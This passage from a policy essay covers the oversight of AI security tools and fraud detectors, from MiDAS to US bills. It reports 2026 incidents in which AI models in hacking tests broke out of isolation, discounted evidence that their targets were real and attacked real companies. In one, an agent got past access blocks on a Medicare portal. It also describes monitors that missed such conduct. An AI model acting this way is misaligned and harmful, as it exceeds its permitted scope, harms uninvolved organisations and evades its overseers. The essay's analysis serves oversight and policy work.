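Security technology nevertheless gained from the change. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) removes anti-malware, antivirus, firewalls and spam filters from the definition of automated decision-making technology, so the old condition about consequential decisions no longer applies to them. It also excludes cybersecurity and fraud prevention activities from the definition of consequential decisions, and the fraud clause no longer mentions facial recognition. Lawyers writing for the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) read this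 second exclusion more narrowly, as covering systems only to the extent that they are used for those activities. On their reading, a bank that reused its fraud scores to set interest rates would still have to follow the law.

One clause does reflect the contest with evaders. A company need not explain a decision to a consumer if that would compromise the confidentiality or integrity of a legally required security or fraud-prevention programme. This exception covers only the damaging information. More scrutiny was lost through changes that apply to every kind of system. Rice lists the duties that were removed, including yearly impact assessments and reports to the attorney general when a system had discriminated.

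California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules exempt firewalls, anti-malware and spam filtering only if these do not replace human decision-making, a condition that Colorado dropped. They also let a business withhold details that would weaken its ability to detect fraud or security incidents.

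### Whether a detector can be public

Clauses like these assume that a detector becomes less effective once people know how it works. Cryptographers have long held the opposite view of ciphers. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment, as long as the key stays secret. An army can change a key overnight but may need years to replace a machine. Publishing the design also lets outsiders find its faults before anyone depends on it, as happened with HAWK.

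The argument for secrecy is stronger for learned detectors than for ciphers, because a detector has no real equivalent of a cipher's key. Someone who obtains a copy of a bank's fraud classifier can privately test invented purchases on it until one gets a low score, much as Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a frozen KataGo. The bank can retrain the classifier, but this takes time and fresh examples, and the new version may share the old one's weaknesses, as the repaired versions of KataGo did.

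Secrecy protects detectors less than their owners might hope, because an evader can learn a lot from seeing which attempts succeed. In Lowd and Meek's experiments, spammers who could send test messages needed to add far fewer words to get past the filter, even though they never saw its design. An owner who relies on secrecy may also not realize when it has failed, as happened to the German investigators who trusted Enigma.

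Some defences can follow Kerckhoffs's principle. CAPTCHAs kept only each puzzle's random choices secret, and device attestation depends on a secret key. A detector that has to classify behaviour from past examples usually can't follow the principle.

Outsiders can oversee a detector without seeing its weights or thresholds. They mainly need to know how often it flags innocent people and what happens when those people object. This information hardly helps anyone evade detection. A detailed list of missed frauds is more sensitive, because it could show thieves which purchases to attempt. The British card-fraud figures show that an industry can publish yearly totals for successful and prevented fraud, though those totals don't reveal how many honest payments the banks refused.

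### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud before anyone outside knew how often it was wrong. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If an employer gave one earnings figure for a quarter, the system could spread it evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then seem to have hidden earnings.

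The system sent suspects a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

In its first review, the agency looked again at 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, and 93% did not involve fraud. A later and larger review covered findings from October 2013 to 2015:

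| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong | Number wrong (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

These figures show that an accusation from MiDAS was more likely to be false than true. They are shares of accusations, not of all claims, so they don't give the false-positive rate needed to compare classifiers. Human involvement seems to have helped, but the staff may have handled different kinds of cases, and they still approved thousands of false findings. The agency stopped making findings by computer alone in 2015, after people began to sue. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

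The case is strong evidence of poor oversight, but it does little to show that an arms race was the cause. Nothing suggests that the errors came from claimants who kept changing their methods. The system applied crude rules to people who had little chance to respond, and publishing its error rate would not have shown anybody how to cheat it. Similar failures happen without a detector. Britain's Post Office, for example, prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers over shortfalls reported by Horizon, an accounting system whose faults it long denied.

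The EU's rules would probably classify a system like MiDAS as high-risk, but a public authority that had it running before December 2027 might not have to comply until August 2030. It is unclear whether Colorado's new law would apply to such a system. The law covers decisions about public benefits but excludes fraud prevention, and it applies to "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not describe a state agency.

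### Tests that reached real companies

Speed is a newer concern because AI agents can now work for hours or days without anyone watching. In 2026, several companies discovered that models in hacking tests had left the test environment and entered real organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three such cases on 30 July. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth and explained how containment had failed. An outside partner had built all four exercises. In each, the model was told that it had no internet access, but Anthropic found that a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not define which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as is usual in tests of maximum ability.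 The four incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its first search, of about 141,000 records of model activity, had missed a set of runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million records and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that seemed to show an internet connection. This found no other cases of similar severity. A person spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 77 years of full-time work. Reviewing activity on this scale therefore requires AI, which can also be misled. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which examines a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to classify everything as unreal.

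Anthropic also had to correct its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought they were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that the targets were real. When it replayed parts of the worst case with clearer signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Outsiders who relied on the July account would have put too much of the blame on how the test was set up.

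OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, described the exercise as a test of maximum hacking ability. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after it had ended and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July.

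Other companies had similar failures. Meta confirmed one, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Some of the longest delays in notification involved agents that were not being tested for hacking. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated access blocks on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to the AI Incident Database. It reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though nobody is known to have lost personal Medicare data. The Australian government only learned of the incident in September, at least 75 days later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in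 November. OpenAI also did not initially disclose that a group of agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had revealed it, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

Speed explains only part of this. Somebody watching a 10-hour run has time to stop it, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents. It also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. After the harm was done, outsiders remained uninformed for weeks or months because of an incomplete search in one case and, at least with the wiki, a decision not to tell them.

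The EU's AI Act does not cover testing done before a model reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. It is unclear how the Act treats a laboratory test that reaches the real world by mistake.

### Where oversight is weak and where it isn't

The best evidence against the arms-race claim is that governments test AI hacking skill directly. AISI has done this for years and publishes many of its results. Few other AI abilities get as much outside scrutiny, and hacking gets it because it is dangerous and adversarial.

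The break-ins also received more outside attention than most company software failures. The Australian Signals Directorate issued its notice three days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic published the full record of the worst incident and agreed to give METR access to its staff and records for at least eight weeks. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI is a government tester and had a full view of the model, but it did not prevent the incident. The test had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

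Testing a model also doesn't necessarily give outsiders any power over it. AISI can report that a model solved its hardest range, but the developer can still release it. And a test of skill reveals little about how a model will behave when an exercise goes wrong. After the real Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic built a reconstruction in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

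Spam filters and antivirus programs have the broadest legal exemptions and probably need new rules the least. Users can see many of the mistakes these programs make, and they can recover a message from the spam folder or switch to another product. Independent laboratories also regularly compare antivirus programs. Bank fraud detection is harder to judge from outside. Customers know when a bank has refused their own payment and can complain, but they can't tell whether it refuses one legitimate payment in a thousand or one in fifty. Banks could close much of this gap in oversight without revealing how their detectors work.

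Oversight is poorest where the people affected can neither see the system nor leave it. Benefit claimants can't choose another unemployment agency, and those in Michigan didn't learn how unreliable MiDAS was until lawsuits and official reviews exposed it. Military and intelligence systems are even harder to examine because the public can't check the results, though committees and special courts may supervise them. Outsiders also can't see or opt out of companies' internal use of powerful agents. The German wiki's owners, Hugging Face and Australia's health officials had not agreed to be involved, and they depended on a developer to notice what its agents had done and tell them.

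## Ways to oversee AI built for security

Oversight of a model that a company never releases has to begin inside the company, because outsiders depend entirely on the developer. One example is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained to test its own products. Rules that apply when a model goes on sale would not cover it, and neither would rules that exempt cybersecurity tools.

### Testing models that stay inside

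Developers can test their internal models on a fixed schedule and report the results to someone outside the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models on dates not tied to product launches. The pilot examined whether AI agents might act against the companies using them. It did not cover hacking skill, but the same arrangement would work for that too. Participation was voluntary, and METR needed the companies' approval to publish non-public facts.

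Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the models the company had on a set date, whether or not they had been released. It has sections on unreleased models and on the review that a model goes through before staff can use it. On the coverage date, 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model was an internal one, slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5.

Reporting test results is more useful if the results trigger limits on the model, and those limits should depend on measured ability rather than stated purpose. For example, a model that takes over a simulated network where no attack route was planted might be allowed to run only on isolated machines, whether its developer calls it an attacker or a defender. The tests also have to match the training. GPT-Red practised on language models, so an ordinary hacking range could miss most of what it learned. An attacker trained by self-play also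 needs testing on the task it practised, against targets it did not encounter in training.

Even when a limit is measured, it can be unclear whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version of the report allowed that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. With this much uncertainty, the developer's choice of indicator can decide whether a model counts as having crossed the threshold. It would be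 safer to choose the indicator before testing and to treat the limit as crossed if the upper end of the estimated range exceeds it.

The direct expense of testing is small. AISI paid about $85 for one attempt at a cyber range with a leading model, so a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500. If a tool that could be finding flaws has to wait for its test results, defenders lose more from the delay than from the expense.

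### Containing tests and training

The break-ins of 2026 show that testing a dangerous skill can itself do harm, and that isolation can fail in several ways. Anthropic's tests were connected to the internet by mistake. AISI allowed internet access deliberately, which was then standard in its hacking tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise, and these affected real people and organisations. OpenAI's October 2026 policy blueprint, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, describes how the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure before reaching Hugging Face.

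Staff would catch the first failure if they tried to reach an outside address from the test machine before each run. This check would not help with the third, which calls for a network with no physical route out, or at least several barriers that do not share a weakness. Training needs the same isolation, because an attacker may make millions of attempts and is rewarded for finding a gap.

Stopping conditions limit the damage when isolation fails. Nine of AISI's 43 runs included an unsanctioned action. If the institute had done the runs one at a time and stopped at the first such action, it would have avoided eight of the nine. Assuming the nine were scattered at random, it would have stopped after four or five runs on average. This works only if somebody notices the action at once, and testers who start all the runs together to save time lose most of the benefit.

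Isolation may also cause a test to underestimate what a model could do for real attackers, who have the internet's manuals and ready-made tools. Testers can copy the most useful material onto the isolated network, which seems worth the effort. METR (2026) reported in August that a first scan of its own tests had found no agents hacking third parties. That is mildly encouraging, though Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

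### Staged access

Under staged access, a developer releases a model's most dangerous abilities first, or only, to people it has vetted. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 describes one model sold in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

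OpenAI has been more willing to widen access. According to TechInformed, its April 2026 plan favoured tiers of vetted users over a small group of approved organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using its Daybreak programme by September. Daybreak Blue supports common defensive work with OpenAI's mainline models, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive work. The company also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, starting with American water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security.

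Staged access addresses the risk that attackers get a new tool on the same day as defenders, but not the risks from the developer's own use of the model. It also depends on the approved users' security. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. If 1% of the 2,000 Daybreak customers lost control of an account each year, attackers would gain 20 accounts. Providers can watch for misuse, but they have a large volume of activity to monitor. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens a month, enough for 120,000 attempts at AISI's exercises at the institute's token limit.

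Neither company has published how often approved users misuse their access or how many legitimate defenders it turns away, so outsiders cannot tell whether vetting works.

### The case against restricting access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that such restrictions do more harm than good. The same model can find a flaw for an attacker or for the person who will repair it, so the outcome depends on who adopts it faster. Saxe expects defenders to gain more because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. They are also already losing, which gives them a strong motive to change. He points to test break-ins as evidence that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes by traditional means, so AI helps such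 a team less.

He also thinks restrictions fail to stop the attackers they are aimed at. Open-weight models are only a few months behind closed ones, so attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams monitor and block them. They can instead remove the safety training from an open model and train it further for attack. Stopping the spread of open models would require more cooperation between the United States and China than he thinks is achievable. He would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, monitor their use, and respond quickly to abuse.

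Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he sees a greater danger if most AI in democracies runs on Chinese models, which would execute commands on the servers those countries depend on. He also points out that the predicted crisis had not arrived. AI that could write persuasive scams had been available for a few years without transforming crime, and threat reports from companies and Britain's cybersecurity agency showed attackers mostly using AI to improve familiar methods.

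OpenAI accepts much of this. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy: criminals "don't need the most advanced frontier models to cause real harm". The company's April plan also expected advanced hacking ability to spread. But OpenAI concludes that the time before it spreads is worth protecting. The October blueprint calls this period a "defender's window", a limited opportunity to strengthen systems. A chart in OpenAI's *The Defense Factory* shows the window as the gap between the defences people have installed and the ability anyone can obtain. A note describes the curves as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts. OpenAI also sells the tools it urges defenders to buy during the window.

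Whether the window is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act. Suppose, using invented figures, that open models are six months behind, and that a water utility needs one month to get approval, two to find and repair its worst flaws and two to install the repairs everywhere. It finishes with a month to spare. If approval takes three months, the utility finishes a month late, and the restriction has harmed the people it was meant to protect. It would therefore be most useful to know how long real defenders, particularly small ones, take from applying for access to installing a fix. WannaCry showed that many organisations are slow to install even a free patch.

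Knowing which models attackers use would also help, but that evidence is easy to misread. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain reported in the autumn of 2026 came partly from cheap open models. Saxe would expect this, but attackers would also use open models if restrictions on the closed ones were working. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give open models to some teams of attackers and closed models to similar teams, then compare how much damage each could do. A small difference would support Saxe, while a large one would mean that the restrictions are keeping useful capabilities from attackers.

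The evidence so far seems to support restrictions on writing exploits more strongly than on finding flaws. Claude Opus 5 found vulnerabilities almost as often as Mythos 5 but produced far fewer working exploits, so a defender without access to Mythos 5, the restricted model, can still do much of the work. Some defenders need exploits to prove that a flaw is serious enough to repair first. Saxe's argument is strongest for them and for small organisations that give up on the application form. His point that skilled teams can already get in anywhere is less reassuring, because much of the worry is about unskilled attackers.

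### Assessors inside the company

AI companies have begun to let outside assessors work inside them, as bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access like that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, but the assessors can read it and publish their conclusions. In November OpenAI, which had used outside testers since GPT-4, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

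The terms of publication decide how much of this reaches the public:

| Assessment | What the assessors could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal records, test scores and interviews | Could redact anything non-public, and removed most of the key evidence |
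| METR's team inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Much what Anthropic's own risk teams see | No veto, but redactions within set categories |
| OpenAI's four assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Even the lightest of these, a review of a company's risk report, produced useful findings. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders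 would have guessed. If hacking ability doubles every five months or so, a conclusion that depends on limited ability must be rechecked often.

The November assessment shows how secrecy can limit even a well-placed assessor. METR could state its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and did. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company would not provide the missing information, and added, "We accept that this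 makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

Under the newer terms Anthropic cannot veto findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that the company decides which facts fall into the categories it may redact. A third party, such as a government agency with cleared staff, could settle disputes over redactions without publishing anything sensitive. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support outside assessors. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay them yet. There is also no standard for what they may see.

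Some critics reject the arrangement altogether. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to the people it assesses, and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have such ties and that it shares a building with employees of AI companies. Still, its published reviews have been critical, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that it is dependent. Gyges is right that METR lacks power, because it can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator that can punish the bank.

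Assessors also become targets. In May 2026, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called the incident a near miss. An assessor that holds details of unreleased attack tools needs security close to the developer's own, which will be difficult for a small non-profit.

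### Rules for disclosing flaws

When a model finds a security flaw, its owner has to decide whom to tell. The US government has faced the same decision for years, and its Vulnerabilities Equities Process is the nearest thing to a precedent. Under a charter published in November 2017, an agency that learns of an undisclosed flaw submits it to a board drawn from several departments, and the NSA handles the paperwork. The board weighs how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. It then either tells the product's maker about the flaw or keeps it secret, in which case it reconsiders within a year.

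The process has well-known gaps. Agencies' agreements with the companies that sell them exploits can keep some flaws from ever reaching the board. Outsiders also can't check how the board balances disclosing flaws against keeping them. The first public yearly figures, for 2023, list 39 disclosures, including ten flaws that the board had earlier decided to keep, but not the number it was still keeping. If the board wrongly decides to keep a flaw, the exploit for it can be stolen, as EternalBlue was.

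AI affects the decision to keep a software flaw secret mainly by making it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 estimated the yearly chance of that happening. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, put it at about 6% for a private stock of exploits, while *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, put it at 15% to 20% for flaws in widely used software. Over five years, a 6% yearly chance compounds to 27% and a 20% yearly chance to 67%. Both estimates predate models that can search a large program for a few thousand dollars. Every company's model can now search the same code, so the argument for secrecy is weaker than it was in 2017.

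The process applies only to the government. A similar rule could require AI developers to report each serious flaw to the software's maintainers within a fixed period, and to publish yearly totals of flaws found, reported and still waiting. The burden would fall largely on maintainers, many of them volunteers, who would have to sort through far more reports. Developers could reduce it by sending a tested repair with each report. The rule would also need an exception for flaws with no quick repair, such as a weakness in a widely used cipher.

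### Changing the structure of the contest

All these measures leave the contest running. Another approach is to remove what the two sides are fighting over, or make it scarce, as card companies did when they targeted spammers' banks and Google did when it limited what extensions can do in its browser. For example, many serious software flaws come from languages that let a program read or write the wrong part of memory. Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in languages that prevent this, without rewriting most of the old code. In 2024 it reported that the share of Android's vulnerabilities with this cause had fallen from 76% to 24% in about five years. Much of the work that Saxe recommends also takes this approach, such as closing exposed administration pages, requiring a second proof of identity at login and dividing up networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything.

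*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two researchers in the US Federal Reserve System, offers a mathematical argument for structural prevention. In the model, attackers and defenders both use AI and both improve. Defenders have to improve detection each time attackers become more capable, while structural prevention keeps working. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the faster AI advances, the greater the advantage of structural prevention over detection.

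A simplified version shows where that is true. Let the attacker's ability start at 1, and add up a defender's spending over four years. Detection must match the attacker's full ability every year. A partial barrier, such as stricter checks on new accounts, keeps its strength and needs only topping up as the attacker improves. Removing the target altogether costs 5, once:

| Attacker's ability | Detection | Partial barrier | Removal |
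|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Doubles each year | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Grows tenfold each year | 1,111 | 1,000 | 5 |

The claim holds for removal, which is the most expensive choice against an attacker who never improves and by far the cheapest against one who improves quickly. For a partial barrier, the saving grows in absolute terms, from 3 to 111, but shrinks as a proportion, because nearly all of the barrier is new each year against a very fast attacker. The advantage therefore grows reliably only when a measure removes the opportunity completely.

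The conclusion also depends on the model's assumptions and its numbers, which are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action, which rules out detection for the worst cases from the start. Real detectors keep some of their value from year to year, since antivirus programs still catch old viruses. Removing one target may also send attackers to another, as happened when chips made payment cards hard to copy.

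Their main policy advice is to limit how many institutions depend on any single AI model, because a flaw in that model would affect them all. This advice is in tension with staged access. OpenAI's Daybreak models are now part of more than 35 security products and services, so one successful attack on those models could weaken many defenders at once. A utility could reduce this risk by having a model from a different developer check its most important repairs, though it would have to pay for a second subscription.

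### What the US proposals would reach

As of December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would probably reach a security model that its developer never releases:

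| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Likely effect on an unreleased security model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations might cover it, but no federal standard would limit it |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before release | The approval requirement would never apply |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended harm to third parties | Evaluators could see it, and the developer could be liable if it broke into someone else's system |

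The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most to address the failures of 2026, because a test that escapes counts as unintended harm to a third party. It would also give inside assessors the legal backing that METR lacks. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and by then, at a doubling time of 4.7 months, models could handle hacking tasks about 14 times as long. The power to block dangerous models might extend any of the three to internal use, if "blocking" covers a company's own staff as well as its customers. Rules written for commercial developers would be unlikely to cover models that intelligence agencies build for themselves.

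State law already covers some of this. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) recommends that Congress build on state laws including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. None of the three federal proposals would override stronger state laws. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn would have overridden much of state law, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing no bill.
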